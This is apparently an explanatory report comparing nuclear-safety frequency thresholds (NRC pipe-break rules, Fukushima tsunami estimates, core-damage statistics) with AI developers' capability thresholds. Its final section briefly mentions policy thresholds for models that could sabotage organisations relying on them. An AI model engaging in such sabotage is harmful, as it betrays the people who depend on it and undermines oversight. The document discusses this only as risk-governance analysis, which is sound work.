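The margin looks very large when measured by area, since an opening 10.1 to 11.2 inches across has six to fourteen times the area of one three or four inches across. Measured by frequency, it is modest if the panel's estimates are averaged arithmetically, although the industry saw it as several layers of caution. Interpolating between the panel's final figures for seven and 14 inches gives a mean frequency for an 11-inch opening of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year with geometric averaging and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with arithmetic averaging.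 These are 25 times and two and a half times below the Commission's cut-off, respectively. For an 18-inch opening in a boiling-water reactor, the frequency is about seven times below the cut-off with geometric averaging and about two times below it with arithmetic averaging.

### Keeping some protection against larger breaks

The staff considered more than the frequency. In 2004 the Commission had told them to remove larger breaks from the design basis but still require plants to be able to deal with them, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. Owners would have had to keep this ability whenever the reactor was running, but could have demonstrated it with less conservative assumptions.

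This is defence in depth, which is particularly useful when experts dispute a frequency. Suppose breaks above the transition size really happen once in 100,000 years. If a plant cannot cope with them, they add 10⁻⁵ a year to its core damage frequency, a tenth of the usual limit. If its emergency cooling fails in one such break out of ten, they add 10⁻⁶. A system that works nine times out of ten therefore offsets a tenfold underestimate of the frequency. Engineers can also test the system, which they cannot do with the frequency.

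The NRC gives much the same reason for keeping defence in depth alongside risk calculations, which is that some uncertainties have not been quantified and others cannot be. It also identified the main difficulty as deciding which layers a plant needs and how good each has to be. Without an answer, a regulator can use defence in depth to justify any requirement, and an owner can remove almost anything and still claim to have preserved it. Risk calculations help because analysts can use them to estimate how much each layer contributes and to see whether two layers depend on the same equipment.

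The rule would also have let the NRC correct a mistake. The agency would have re-examined the frequency of pipe breaks from time to time, and could have changed the transition size if the frequency had risen enough to make the risk from larger breaks unacceptable. Owners would then have had to restore equipment or make other changes to comply. The NRC proposed to waive its usual cost test for these changes. Without the waiver, owners who had relaxed their plants based on one estimate could have resisted tightening them again when the estimate changed.

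### Earthquakes and the remaining margin

The panel had left out earthquakes, so the staff studied them separately. An earthquake could break a pipe directly if the pipe already had a large crack. In 26 calculations for eastern plants, an earthquake expected once in 100,000 or a million years would break the pipe only if the crack went at least about 30% of the way through the wall and 145 degrees around the pipe. In pressurized-water reactors, all the cracks found so far had been considerably smaller. In boiling-water reactors, stress corrosion had produced large cracks, but the NRC judged that its own and the industry's programmes were controlling the problem.

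An earthquake could also bring down the support of a steam generator or other heavy component, and the component would then tear the pipe. The NRC studied this at two plants, using Livermore's revised hazard curves from 1994. EPRI studied three others with newer curves. Its highest result was 6 × 10⁻⁶ pipe failures a year, several times higher than the range in the 2026 Idaho report. The NRC noted that all five results were below 10⁻⁵ and left the transition size unchanged.

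That comparison was too generous because it set the earthquake frequency against the whole allowance. Breaks from other causes also count toward the allowance. Adding the panel's arithmetic mean of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for an 11-inch opening to the EPRI plant's earthquake frequency gives a total of 10⁻⁵, which leaves no margin. With the geometric mean, the total is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶.

The staff had a better argument for not changing the break size. An earthquake strong enough to tear out a main coolant pipe would probably disable several cooling systems too, so designing the plant for a larger break would help little. Defence in depth also helps least in this situation, because one event can defeat several layers. The sensible response is to strengthen the supports and anchor the equipment, which requires the owner to know the particular plant's weaknesses.

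The NRC required owners to show, before using the rule, that the general studies applied to their own plant and site. Four industry commenters objected that the existing results were good enough. The agency replied that its example plants had not been chosen to cover the worst conditions, and that it made no sense to relax the cooling requirements at a plant where earthquakes alone might cause large breaks more often than once in 100,000 years.

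### Objections from both sides

Industry groups wanted the rule but thought the transition size was too cautious. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggested setting it at a 16-inch pipe for boiling-water reactors, and the owners of those reactors wanted the NRC to use the 95th percentile with no added margin. The Westinghouse group asked for separate sizes for the hot and cold sides of the coolant loop and urged the agency not to settle for a "needlessly conservative" rule. The NRC refused the separate sizes because the panel had not estimated the two sides separately. The Westinghouse group also conceded that the larger size would still bring its members substantial benefits and would leave room for surprises, which weakened its case for a smaller one.

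In November 2006 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the Commission not to issue the rule in its current form, mainly because it wanted more defence in depth for large breaks. It also wanted owners to show that the NRC's earthquake results covered their plants. The staff made so many changes in response that the NRC published the entire rule for comment again in 2009.

The rule never took effect. The staff sent the Commission a final draft in late 2010 but withdrew it after the Fukushima accident, and the agency dropped the project in 2016, after more than a decade of work. US plants still needed emergency cooling designed for a complete break of the largest pipe. The issue came up again with the proposal to allow more highly enriched fuel.

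By the last draft, experts' disagreement about the transition size was fairly narrow, since both the industry and the staff could accept the size of a large attached pipe. That disagreement therefore doesn't explain why the effort failed. It was harder to agree on how well a plant should cope with larger breaks.

### The British approach to natural hazards

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation puts some of the margin into the frequency estimate. Its *Safety Assessment Principles*, which guide its inspectors, call for plants to withstand natural hazards up to a severity that, on a conservative estimate, is exceeded no more than once in 10,000 years. For faults that start inside the plant, the cut-off is about once in 100,000 years.

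The word "conservatively" makes the design depend on how much analysts know about the site. If they use the 84th percentile of the hazard estimate, one standard deviation above the median on a logarithmic scale, a plant at a site where the error factor is 3 must withstand an earthquake whose median frequency is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. At a site where the error factor is 10, the median frequency is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the plant must withstand a rarer and stronger earthquake. A narrower distribution can lower the design level, which gives owners a reason to pay for better studies but also to prefer analysts who give narrow ranges. The regulator therefore has to check the distribution as closely as the result.

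The principles also call for protection against cliff edges, which are points where a slightly worse event would cause much more harm. For example, a flood that stops ten centimetres below the top of a sea wall does no damage, but one that rises ten centimetres above it may flood every pump in the basement. If the estimated flood level is too low, a plant with watertight pump rooms is in much less danger than one with a higher wall and no protection behind it.

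### Sorting events by frequency: the 2026 proposal

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" wherever feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on credible and realistic risks. The NRC responded with its July 2026 proposed rule on reactor licensing, oversight and siting. One of the rule's 17 parts would define design basis events and beyond design basis events in the regulations for the first time in a way that lets designers sort them by frequency. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying the package would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The NRC estimates that the whole package would save a net $1.86 billion before discounting.

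The numbers are in a draft guide, DG-1454. The advisory committee, usually known as ACRS, sets them out in a letter to Nieh, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026):

| Frequency of the initiating event per reactor-year | Category | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more | Design basis | Conservative analysis of the safety systems |
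| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | Beyond design basis | Realistic analysis, which may count other equipment that the event leaves working |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

For the first two categories, designers compare the thresholds with the upper 95% confidence bound on the frequency, not the mean. For the lowest category, the letter says only that they must consider uncertainties. For the middle category, designers must also show that defence in depth is adequate and look for cliff-edge effects.

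At a meeting on 8 July, recorded in the NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), the staff said they had chosen the frequency of initiating events instead of that of whole accident sequences because data on initiating events are easier to get and designers can sort the events without a detailed probabilistic risk assessment. The staff left the numbers out of the regulation so that applicants could propose and justify different ones.

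Future applicants would have to use the new definitions. Owners of existing plants could choose to, but the staff intend them to adopt the whole scheme or none of it. Kevin Coyne of the NRC said that when the staff compared the thresholds with operating data, some events moved into the design basis and others moved out. The sudden ejection of a control rod would probably be removed. The loss of an important electrical bus, which supplies power to safety equipment, happens about once in 1,000 years per reactor and would be added. Coyne thought this addition would be difficult for existing plants to deal with. The all-or-nothing condition is one of the better features of the proposal, because without it an owner could adopt only the relaxations and get the savings without having to examine the loss of a bus.

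### What the 95% bound does

Like any test based on the 95th percentile, this one is stricter than a test of the mean when uncertainty is moderate and more lenient when it is extreme. With an error factor of 1,000, an event whose 95% bound is just below 10⁻⁶ has a mean of nearly 7 × 10⁻⁶. If designers also apply the bound at the lowest threshold, they could leave out an event whose mean frequency is nearly seven times that threshold. Requiring both the mean and the 95% bound to be below 10⁻⁶ would prevent this.

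Even with a fixed threshold, the result also depends on how analysts combine experts' estimates. Coolant-pipe breaks would stay under their own regulation, but the panel's figures for the largest break in a pressurized-water reactor illustrate how this could affect other events. With geometric averaging, the 95th percentile is 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year, and designers could ignore an event that rare. With the mixture method, it is about forty times higher, roughly 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and designers would have to analyse an event that frequent.

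There will also be little data behind the thresholds for new designs. Operators starting from the Jeffreys prior need about 19,000 reactor-years without an event to bring the 95% upper bound on its frequency below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and 1.9 million to bring it below 10⁻⁶. The world's conventional reactors together have just enough experience to meet the 10⁻⁴ requirement. But applicants for new types of reactor would have to use the scheme, and a new type with a different coolant starts with no experience. They will estimate frequencies from similar equipment elsewhere, physical models and expert judgment.

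Designers also have to decide what counts as one event. If a type of pipe failure happens 3 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, an analyst could divide the failures by location into four equal groups, each with a frequency of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the lowest threshold. The NRC says its guide describes acceptable ways of grouping events, which should prevent the cruder forms of this splitting. But a hundred separate events, each with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷, would still add up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. If all of them led to core damage, they would reach half the usual limit without anyone having analysed them. A PRA would reveal this, but the scheme lets designers sort events without one.

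### What stays in regardless of frequency

The NRC would keep several requirements that don't depend on the thresholds. Plants would still have to deal with station blackout, meaning the loss of all alternating-current power, and with ordinary upsets in which the control rods fail to go in. The agency had added both requirements after experience revealed risks outside the original design basis. Robert Martin, a committee member, worried that applicants might use a low calculated frequency to turn these analyses into a formality. The staff answered that such a figure might support a request for an exemption but would not remove the requirement. Designers would also have to assume a large release from the fuel, however rarely they expect such a release, and show that the plant's barriers contain it well enough.

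The package even contains a new bound, which the NRC would use to decide how thoroughly an applicant must investigate a site. The NRC would look at the dose at the site boundary if a severe external hazard caused widespread equipment failure, counting only the natural physical and chemical properties of the radioactive material as protection. Reactors with a dose below 25 rem would face less demanding siting rules. This test doesn't require anyone to estimate the hazard's frequency, but it still requires a judgment about which accidents are credible. The ACRS pointed out that the guidance does not make clear whether designers must consider a runaway increase in power with no shutdown, which in some very small reactors could be worse than a loss of cooling.

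### How the committee and critics responded

The committee called the frequency thresholds viable and supported the package as a whole, but it suggested changes, including limits on consequences within each category, because risk depends on consequences as well as frequency. The draft requires a conservative analysis for an event just above 10⁻⁴ that would harm nobody, but not for one just below 10⁻⁶ that could cause a large release.

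The ACRS's most important criticism is that the draft guide treats compliance with the existing regulations as enough to ensure defence in depth. The committee agreed that this holds for large water-cooled reactors, because the NRC wrote those regulations for them and added to them as operating experience exposed their weaknesses. It does not follow for a reactor with a new coolant and no such history, so the committee thought these designs would need a separate assessment of their layers of protection. That seems right, because these designs will have the least certain accident frequencies and therefore need the layers most.

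The committee was also concerned about the part of the package that would let owners approve more changes themselves. An owner could use a PRA to show that a change adds less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to core damage frequency and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year to the frequency of large early releases, provided that the totals stay below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. These limits are half those for the lowest-risk region of Regulatory Guide 1.174, but twenty changes just under the limit would add nearly 10⁻⁵ a year to core damage frequency. Owners must also maintain defence in depth and safety margins. A draft of the committee's letter, which its vice chair read aloud at the July meeting, said they would have very little guidance on how to judge this. The draft recommended that early NRC audits concentrate on those judgments.

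Opinions were further apart outside the committee. Jon Facemire of the Nuclear Energy Institute told the NRC meeting that the thresholds were reasonable and in line with precedent, but asked how they fitted with other guidance, which considers events with frequencies as low as 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the NRC, said the agency was pushing PRA beyond the state of the art. Lyman wanted a core of fixed requirements that apply to every plant and that the public can understand, and feared that a collection of case-by-case alternatives was leading to "chaos".

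Lyman's objection has some force here because applicants may propose their own thresholds as well as their own frequencies. But the NRC designed its fixed requirements around water-cooled reactors, and some make little sense for other types. A compromise would let applicants choose their methods but hold every design to the same thresholds, statistic and minimum number of independent barriers.

The NRC had not issued a final version of the rule by early December 2026. In July, Nieh was aiming for the Commission to review one around the end of the year or early in 2027. The agency has meanwhile finished other work under the executive order. In October it completed a rule on using test data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes this as the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under the order. In November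 it announced another rule, which limits the advisory committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The staff will have to decide which issues qualify before the committee has looked at them.

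## How the estimates have fared against events

Designers using the 2026 proposal would sort events by estimated frequency, but operating experience provides a check on only some of those estimates. The check is good for pumps and valves because they fail often. The NRC guide by Siu and colleagues reports that component failure rates in operating records generally agree with the values in PRAs. Researchers who compared whole safety systems found reasonable agreement for four of five types and had too few data to judge the fifth. For expert judgments about pipe breaks, the only direct check is on the smallest breaks.

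### Small pipe breaks

In 2008 the NRC compared its panel's estimates for breaks releasing more than 100 gallons a minute with US records through 2006. The rates are per calendar year, assuming reactors run 80% of the time.

| Reactor type and component | Panel's mean | Rate from the record | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water, all | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 in 1,023 reactor-years |
| Pressurized-water, all | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 9 in 1,986 reactor-years |
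| Pressurized-water, steam generator tubes | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 8 |
| Pressurized-water, everything else | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |

The panel's last two figures don't add up to its total because the NRC combined the panelists' answers separately for each row.

The close match for boiling-water reactors is only weak evidence for the panel's estimate. These reactors had no small breaks, so the NRC used the frequency that would give a 50% chance of seeing none. The Jeffreys prior would have given 3.9 × 10⁻⁴. By the rule of three, any estimate below about 2.3 × 10⁻³ was consistent with the record, including one a thousand times lower than the panel's.

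For pressurized-water reactors, most of the difference comes from components other than steam generator tubes. The only event occurred in 1991 at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, where an instrument fitting failed and leaked about 130 gallons a minute. The panel expected such failures nearly five times as often because stress corrosion was attacking small nozzles. With only one event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is also 1.9 × 10⁻³, so the record could not show that the panel was wrong.

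The panelists had seen most of this record before they gave their estimates, and simply copying the historical rate of tube ruptures would have matched it almost perfectly. The years since are a fairer test. Sallaberry and colleagues list 15 tube ruptures worldwide since 1975, none in the United States after February 2000. The country's roughly 65 pressurized-water reactors accumulated about 1,300 reactor-years between the panel's work and mid-2024. At the panel's rate, about five ruptures would be expected in that time, with about a 1% chance of none. The panel had expected the rate to fall slightly as owners replaced their steam generators, but it seems to have fallen much further. The estimate was therefore a poor forecast, though it erred on the cautious side.

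None of this tests the panel's mean for the largest break, 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Even if the true frequency were ten thousand times higher, the chance of seeing no such break in those 1,300 reactor-years would have been about 70%. Steam generator tubes, which account for most of the small breaks on record, are too narrow to cause a large one. To estimate large breaks, panelists had to judge how much rarer a large opening is than a small one, and their answers ranged over a factor of ten million. The small-break record is also no help in choosing how to average those answers, because the methods give nearly the same results for small breaks.

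### Tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water reached 15.5 metres above the local reference level, and parts of the site were only 10 metres above it. The flood knocked out the emergency power, and three reactor cores melted. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) sets out the earlier estimates of the highest tsunami at the site:

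| Date | Basis | Wave height in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Tsunami from the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 to 5.0 |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake offshore | 8.4 to 10.2, reaching 13.7 to 15.7 on land |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a repeat of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
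| 2009 | The society's method with newer data on tides and the seabed | 6.1 |

The disagreement was about where large earthquakes could start. A government research body had concluded in 2002 that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, the undersea fault zone off the coast. The civil engineers' method did not include such a source off Fukushima. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the method fixed the list of earthquake sources in advance. Analysts varied the details of each listed earthquake, so their results appeared to allow for uncertainty, but they could not add a source.

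The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), argued that nobody had ever recorded a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima. Japanese records of earthquake damage go back to the year 599. Even if they were complete, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻³ a year on the frequency of an event missing from 1,400 years of records. That bound is twenty times the US limit on core damage frequency.

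Sand and mud found far inland on the coast north of the plant were also evidence of a very large tsunami in 869. Research published in 2001 suggested that such waves return every 800 to 1,100 years. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, write that a 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis had already given the 869 tsunami one of the highest intensity ratings in Japan and cited 19 earlier studies. They were replying to later claims that nobody had documented it before 2001.

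In a 2006 conference paper, *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, TEPCO's own engineers warned that a tsunami could exceed the design height. The company's researchers found a roughly 10% chance in 50 years that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences, or about 2 × 10⁻³ a year, according to *Japan engineers knew tsunami could overwhelm Fukushima plant*, a 2011 Reuters report in The Express Tribune. That estimate used the most conservative assumptions, and not every such wave would have damaged a core. But a regulator who gave those assumptions a weight of only 5%, and 95% to the view that no such wave was possible, would still have arrived at a mean frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year.

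### What TEPCO did with the disagreement

TEPCO acted on the estimates it accepted, raising the seawater pumps after the 2002 estimate and again after the 2009 one. In September 2008, managers discussing the trial calculations received an internal paper that called measures against a higher tsunami "indispensable", according to the news report *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant*. The company then asked the civil engineers' society to review its method, and expected the review to last until 2012 and a new method to follow in 2013. Another news report, *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*, says the company presented the trial results to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

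In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a TEPCO spokesman said the trial calculation had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". TEPCO also argued that the results could not have compelled it to act because experts disagreed about how to estimate the earthquake.

This defence has some merit. The trial assumed a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, and the real one released about sixteen times as much energy, so the close match between 15.7 and 15.5 metres was partly luck. The government's own hazard map forecast no earthquake above magnitude 8 off Fukushima. But TEPCO could have sealed doorways or put some generators and batteries on higher ground without deciding which model was right. The National Research Council lists these among the less disruptive options and says they might not have saved the plant but could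 have reduced the damage and given operators more time. The Council was puzzled by the lack of urgency because TEPCO had acted on earlier information about tsunamis. The company was also still acting on new information about earthquakes. After an earthquake hit another of its plants in 2007, it gave Fukushima Daiichi a new fire-suppression system and an earthquake-resistant emergency centre, and both helped in 2011.

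The tsunami estimate made before 2011 was close for the Onagawa plant but far too low for Fukushima Daini, as it was for Daiichi. In figures from Synolakis and Kânoğlu, Onagawa, which was closer to the epicentre, had an estimate of 13.6 metres and met a wave of 13 metres. The plant stood at 14.8 metres and lost two of its eight emergency diesel generators. At Daini, 10 kilometres south of Daiichi, the estimate was 5 metres and the wave was 9. The flood damaged nine of Daini's twelve diesel generators, but one outside power line survived, which did much to prevent a meltdown, and the staff brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown. Daiichi lost all six of its outside lines and twelve of its thirteen generators.

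### Earthquakes stronger than the design

On 16 July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck near TEPCO's seven-reactor Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on Japan's west coast. The shaking at some of the reactors was more than twice the design level. A transformer caught fire and a little radioactive water leaked into the sea, but the reactors shut down safely, and inspectors found no significant damage to the safety systems.

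A magnitude 5.8 earthquake on 23 August 2011 shook the North Anna plant in Virginia beyond its design level. The plant lost outside power, and one of its four emergency diesels failed. Casks of spent fuel weighing more than 100 tons slid by up to four and a half inches. Inspectors again found no significant damage to safety equipment, and the NRC let the plant restart in November. In the March 2011 earthquake, according to the American Nuclear Society, shaking at the Japanese plants exceeded design levels by up to 25% in a few places, but the safety systems worked until the tsunami arrived.

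The estimates of shaking were therefore too low at several plants, but the margins in the buildings and equipment made up for it. Engineers add conservatism at each step, so a building designed for a certain level of shaking usually survives much more. Flood damage increases abruptly once water passes a certain height, so the same proportional error is much more dangerous in a flood estimate than in an earthquake estimate.

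The exceedances still count against the hazard estimates. If each Japanese site exceeded its design level once in 10,000 years, there would be an exceedance somewhere in the country at most about once in 500 years, since Japan has fewer than twenty sites. Two earthquakes caused exceedances at three or more sites in under four years. Japanese rules did not tie the design level to a frequency, so no one had promised that exceedances would be that rare, but the levels were plainly not extreme. The IAEA blames reliance on the historical earthquake record. Practice elsewhere was to add a margin to the largest recorded earthquake, assume that it could happen closer to the site, and look at similar faults around the world.

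Some of the scatter may be hard for anyone to predict. Daiichi and Daini were about equally far from the fault and had similar soil and buildings, but their instruments recorded significantly different shaking. Records from the two groups of reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa also differed by more than the usual models could explain. A panel that only weighted those models against each other would have been too confident.

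### Core-damage accidents worldwide

The broadest check is to divide the world's core-damage accidents by its reactor-years. After Fukushima several researchers did this, among them Cochran, Gallucci, Kaiser, and Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence. Siu and colleagues compiled the results:

| Estimate | What it counts | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 damaged power reactors, including early and experimental ones | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
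| Cochran, 2011 | 3 Fukushima reactors, among boiling-water reactors with similar containments | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6 reactors, leaving out doubtful cases | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | Chernobyl and 3 Fukushima reactors, adjusted downward | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Kaiser, 2012 | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gallucci, 2012 | Accidents and US near misses, for inland US plants | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

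The PRAs of 61 US reactors gave core damage frequencies from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ a year, with an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. WASH-1400 gave the same figure in 1975. Estimates from accident counts are two to forty times higher.

How surprising the record is depends on how accidents are counted. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, 0.77 accidents would be expected in the 15,400 reactor-years behind Cochran's later estimate. The chance of three or more is about 4%, and the chance of four or more is 0.8%. The chance of six or more is about one in 7,000, but that calculation assumes the three Fukushima meltdowns were independent, and one tsunami caused all of them. Core damage frequency is the average number of damaged cores per reactor-year, so all three meltdowns should count toward it. For judging how much evidence the record contains, it is better to count Fukushima as one accident.

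US experience alone is compatible with the PRAs. One accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years gives an estimated frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁴. If the true frequency were 5 × 10⁻⁵, there would have been a 17% chance of at least one accident.

Other researchers have counted a wider range of events. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks events by their cost in dollars instead of the official severity scale and finds more than three times as many. This gives statisticians more data, but many of the events did not damage a core, so the result is not comparable with a core damage frequency.

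PRA practitioners object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl had a design that no US plant uses, and Siu and colleagues point out that even among US plants the assessed frequencies differ more than tenfold. The method also treats reactors as if they never improve, although owners changed plants and procedures after each major accident. The NRC gave these reasons when it rejected a request to use worldwide statistics in the licence renewal of the Davis-Besse plant. Siu and colleagues still see some use for the statistics, because a large gap between the statistics and PRA estimates should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

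These objections are sound for a single plant, since nobody should assign the world average to a particular reactor in Ohio. They are less convincing as a defence of PRA in general, because practitioners can say after every accident that owners have fixed its cause, and the next accident may have a cause that the PRAs also missed. To test the claim, we can stop the count at a fixed date and look at what happened afterwards. The world's reactors have added at least 4,600 reactor-years since Cochran's 2012 estimate without another core-damage accident. If the frequency were still 4 × 10⁻⁴, the chance of having no accident in that time would be about 16%, or 30% if Fukushima counts as one accident. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ it would be 79%. The record since 2012 therefore favours the lower figure, but not strongly enough to settle the matter.

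### What elicitation could have caught

Some of these failures came from wrong estimates of frequency. The panel overestimated how often tubes would rupture, and Japanese engineers underestimated how often strong shaking would occur. Elicitation is meant to improve such estimates, and training, better questions and tests of experts' calibration all help. They help less when the frequency changes, as it did for tube ruptures when owners replaced their steam generators.

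Other failures came from an event or a dependence that the analysis left out. Japan's hazard map divided the offshore fault into segments and gave each a probability, but left out earthquakes that break several segments at once. Early PRAs omitted accidents during shutdown until a French study around 1990 found that they could be as frequent as accidents at full power. Elicitation can catch such omissions only if the organisers ask what is missing. Japan already had a form of elicitation for tsunamis. *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*, by Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama, took the weights for rival hypotheses from a questionnaire to tsunami and earthquake experts. But experts who weight a list of hypotheses don't necessarily add the missing ones.

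A SSHAC study would probably have done better, because its team has to consider every model the wider scientific community has proposed. The government's 2002 conclusion and the research on the 869 tsunami were public, and two papers from 2007 and 2008 had suggested that magnitude 9 earthquakes could happen at any fault zone of this type. The team might have given these views little weight, but even that would have raised the mean considerably. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority later recalculated the tsunami hazard off Fukushima as it stood on the day before the earthquake. Waves as high as those of 2011 were more frequent under a newer model of tsunami sources than under the conventional one, although the newer model's developers had hindsight.

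Engineers, unlike seismologists, could have told TEPCO that one flood would disable twelve of its thirteen diesels. They could have walked through the plant and noted what stood below a given water level, without estimating how often the water would reach it. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami had already given them a reason to look when it flooded the pumps at the Madras plant in India, where operators shut the reactor down safely.

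The failure to act on the 2008 calculations was different, because TEPCO already had the number it needed. More elicitation could have made things worse, since the company gave disagreement among experts as its reason for waiting. At 2 × 10⁻³ a year, the chance of a tsunami that would test or overrun the defences was about 1% over the five years from the trial calculations to the planned new method. At 10⁻⁴ a year, it would have been 0.05%. A regulator can limit this risk by requiring in advance that, when a credible study raises an estimate, the owner report it within weeks and protect the most vulnerable equipment while the experts continue to argue.

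## What thresholds for AI danger rest on today

Nuclear analysts can check some of their estimates against more than 20,000 reactor-years of operation. AI developers have a few years of records, from models they keep replacing. Their thresholds mostly describe what a model can do rather than how often it will cause harm.

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra safeguards, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size, as the core damage limit does for reactors. A harm threshold specifies only the size of the harm, and lawmakers use it to define which risks developers must plan for. An incident threshold determines which events developers must report.

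### Capability thresholds in developers' policies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the policies define dangerous capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, and eight include conditions for halting development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four capability thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could substitute for the world's few leading specialists in developing new chemical or biological weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The other two cover models that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and models that could automate research. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends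 that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, for example that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is a claim about probability, but Anthropic does not quantify "significantly".

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't. In the first version of the policy, issued in 2023, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026 and still listed the July version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

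The threshold for automated research is the most precisely defined. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, doubling would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

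Even this definition left room for disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements can both be true, because the policy counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models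 to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce new ways. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI deploys a model with High capability only after it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, after testing an upcoming model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It based this conclusion on test results and expert assessments, without estimating how often anyone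 would use the model in an attack.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a form of margin by setting "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability before the next full assessment. Google can adjust these thresholds if progress speeds up. Once a model reaches a critical capability, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model and how often related events have happened. For misuse, it also considers what other public models can do. If a competitor already offers a similar model with few safeguards, Google may judge that its own adds little risk, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. The framework does not define acceptable risk as a probability, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve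 "some level of subjective analysis".

### Thresholds in the laws and the European code

GovAI notes that developers' policies became a basis for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their own capability thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law sets numbers for severity but not for probability, so developers could argue about whether a yearly chance of one in a thousand, or one in a million, is "material".

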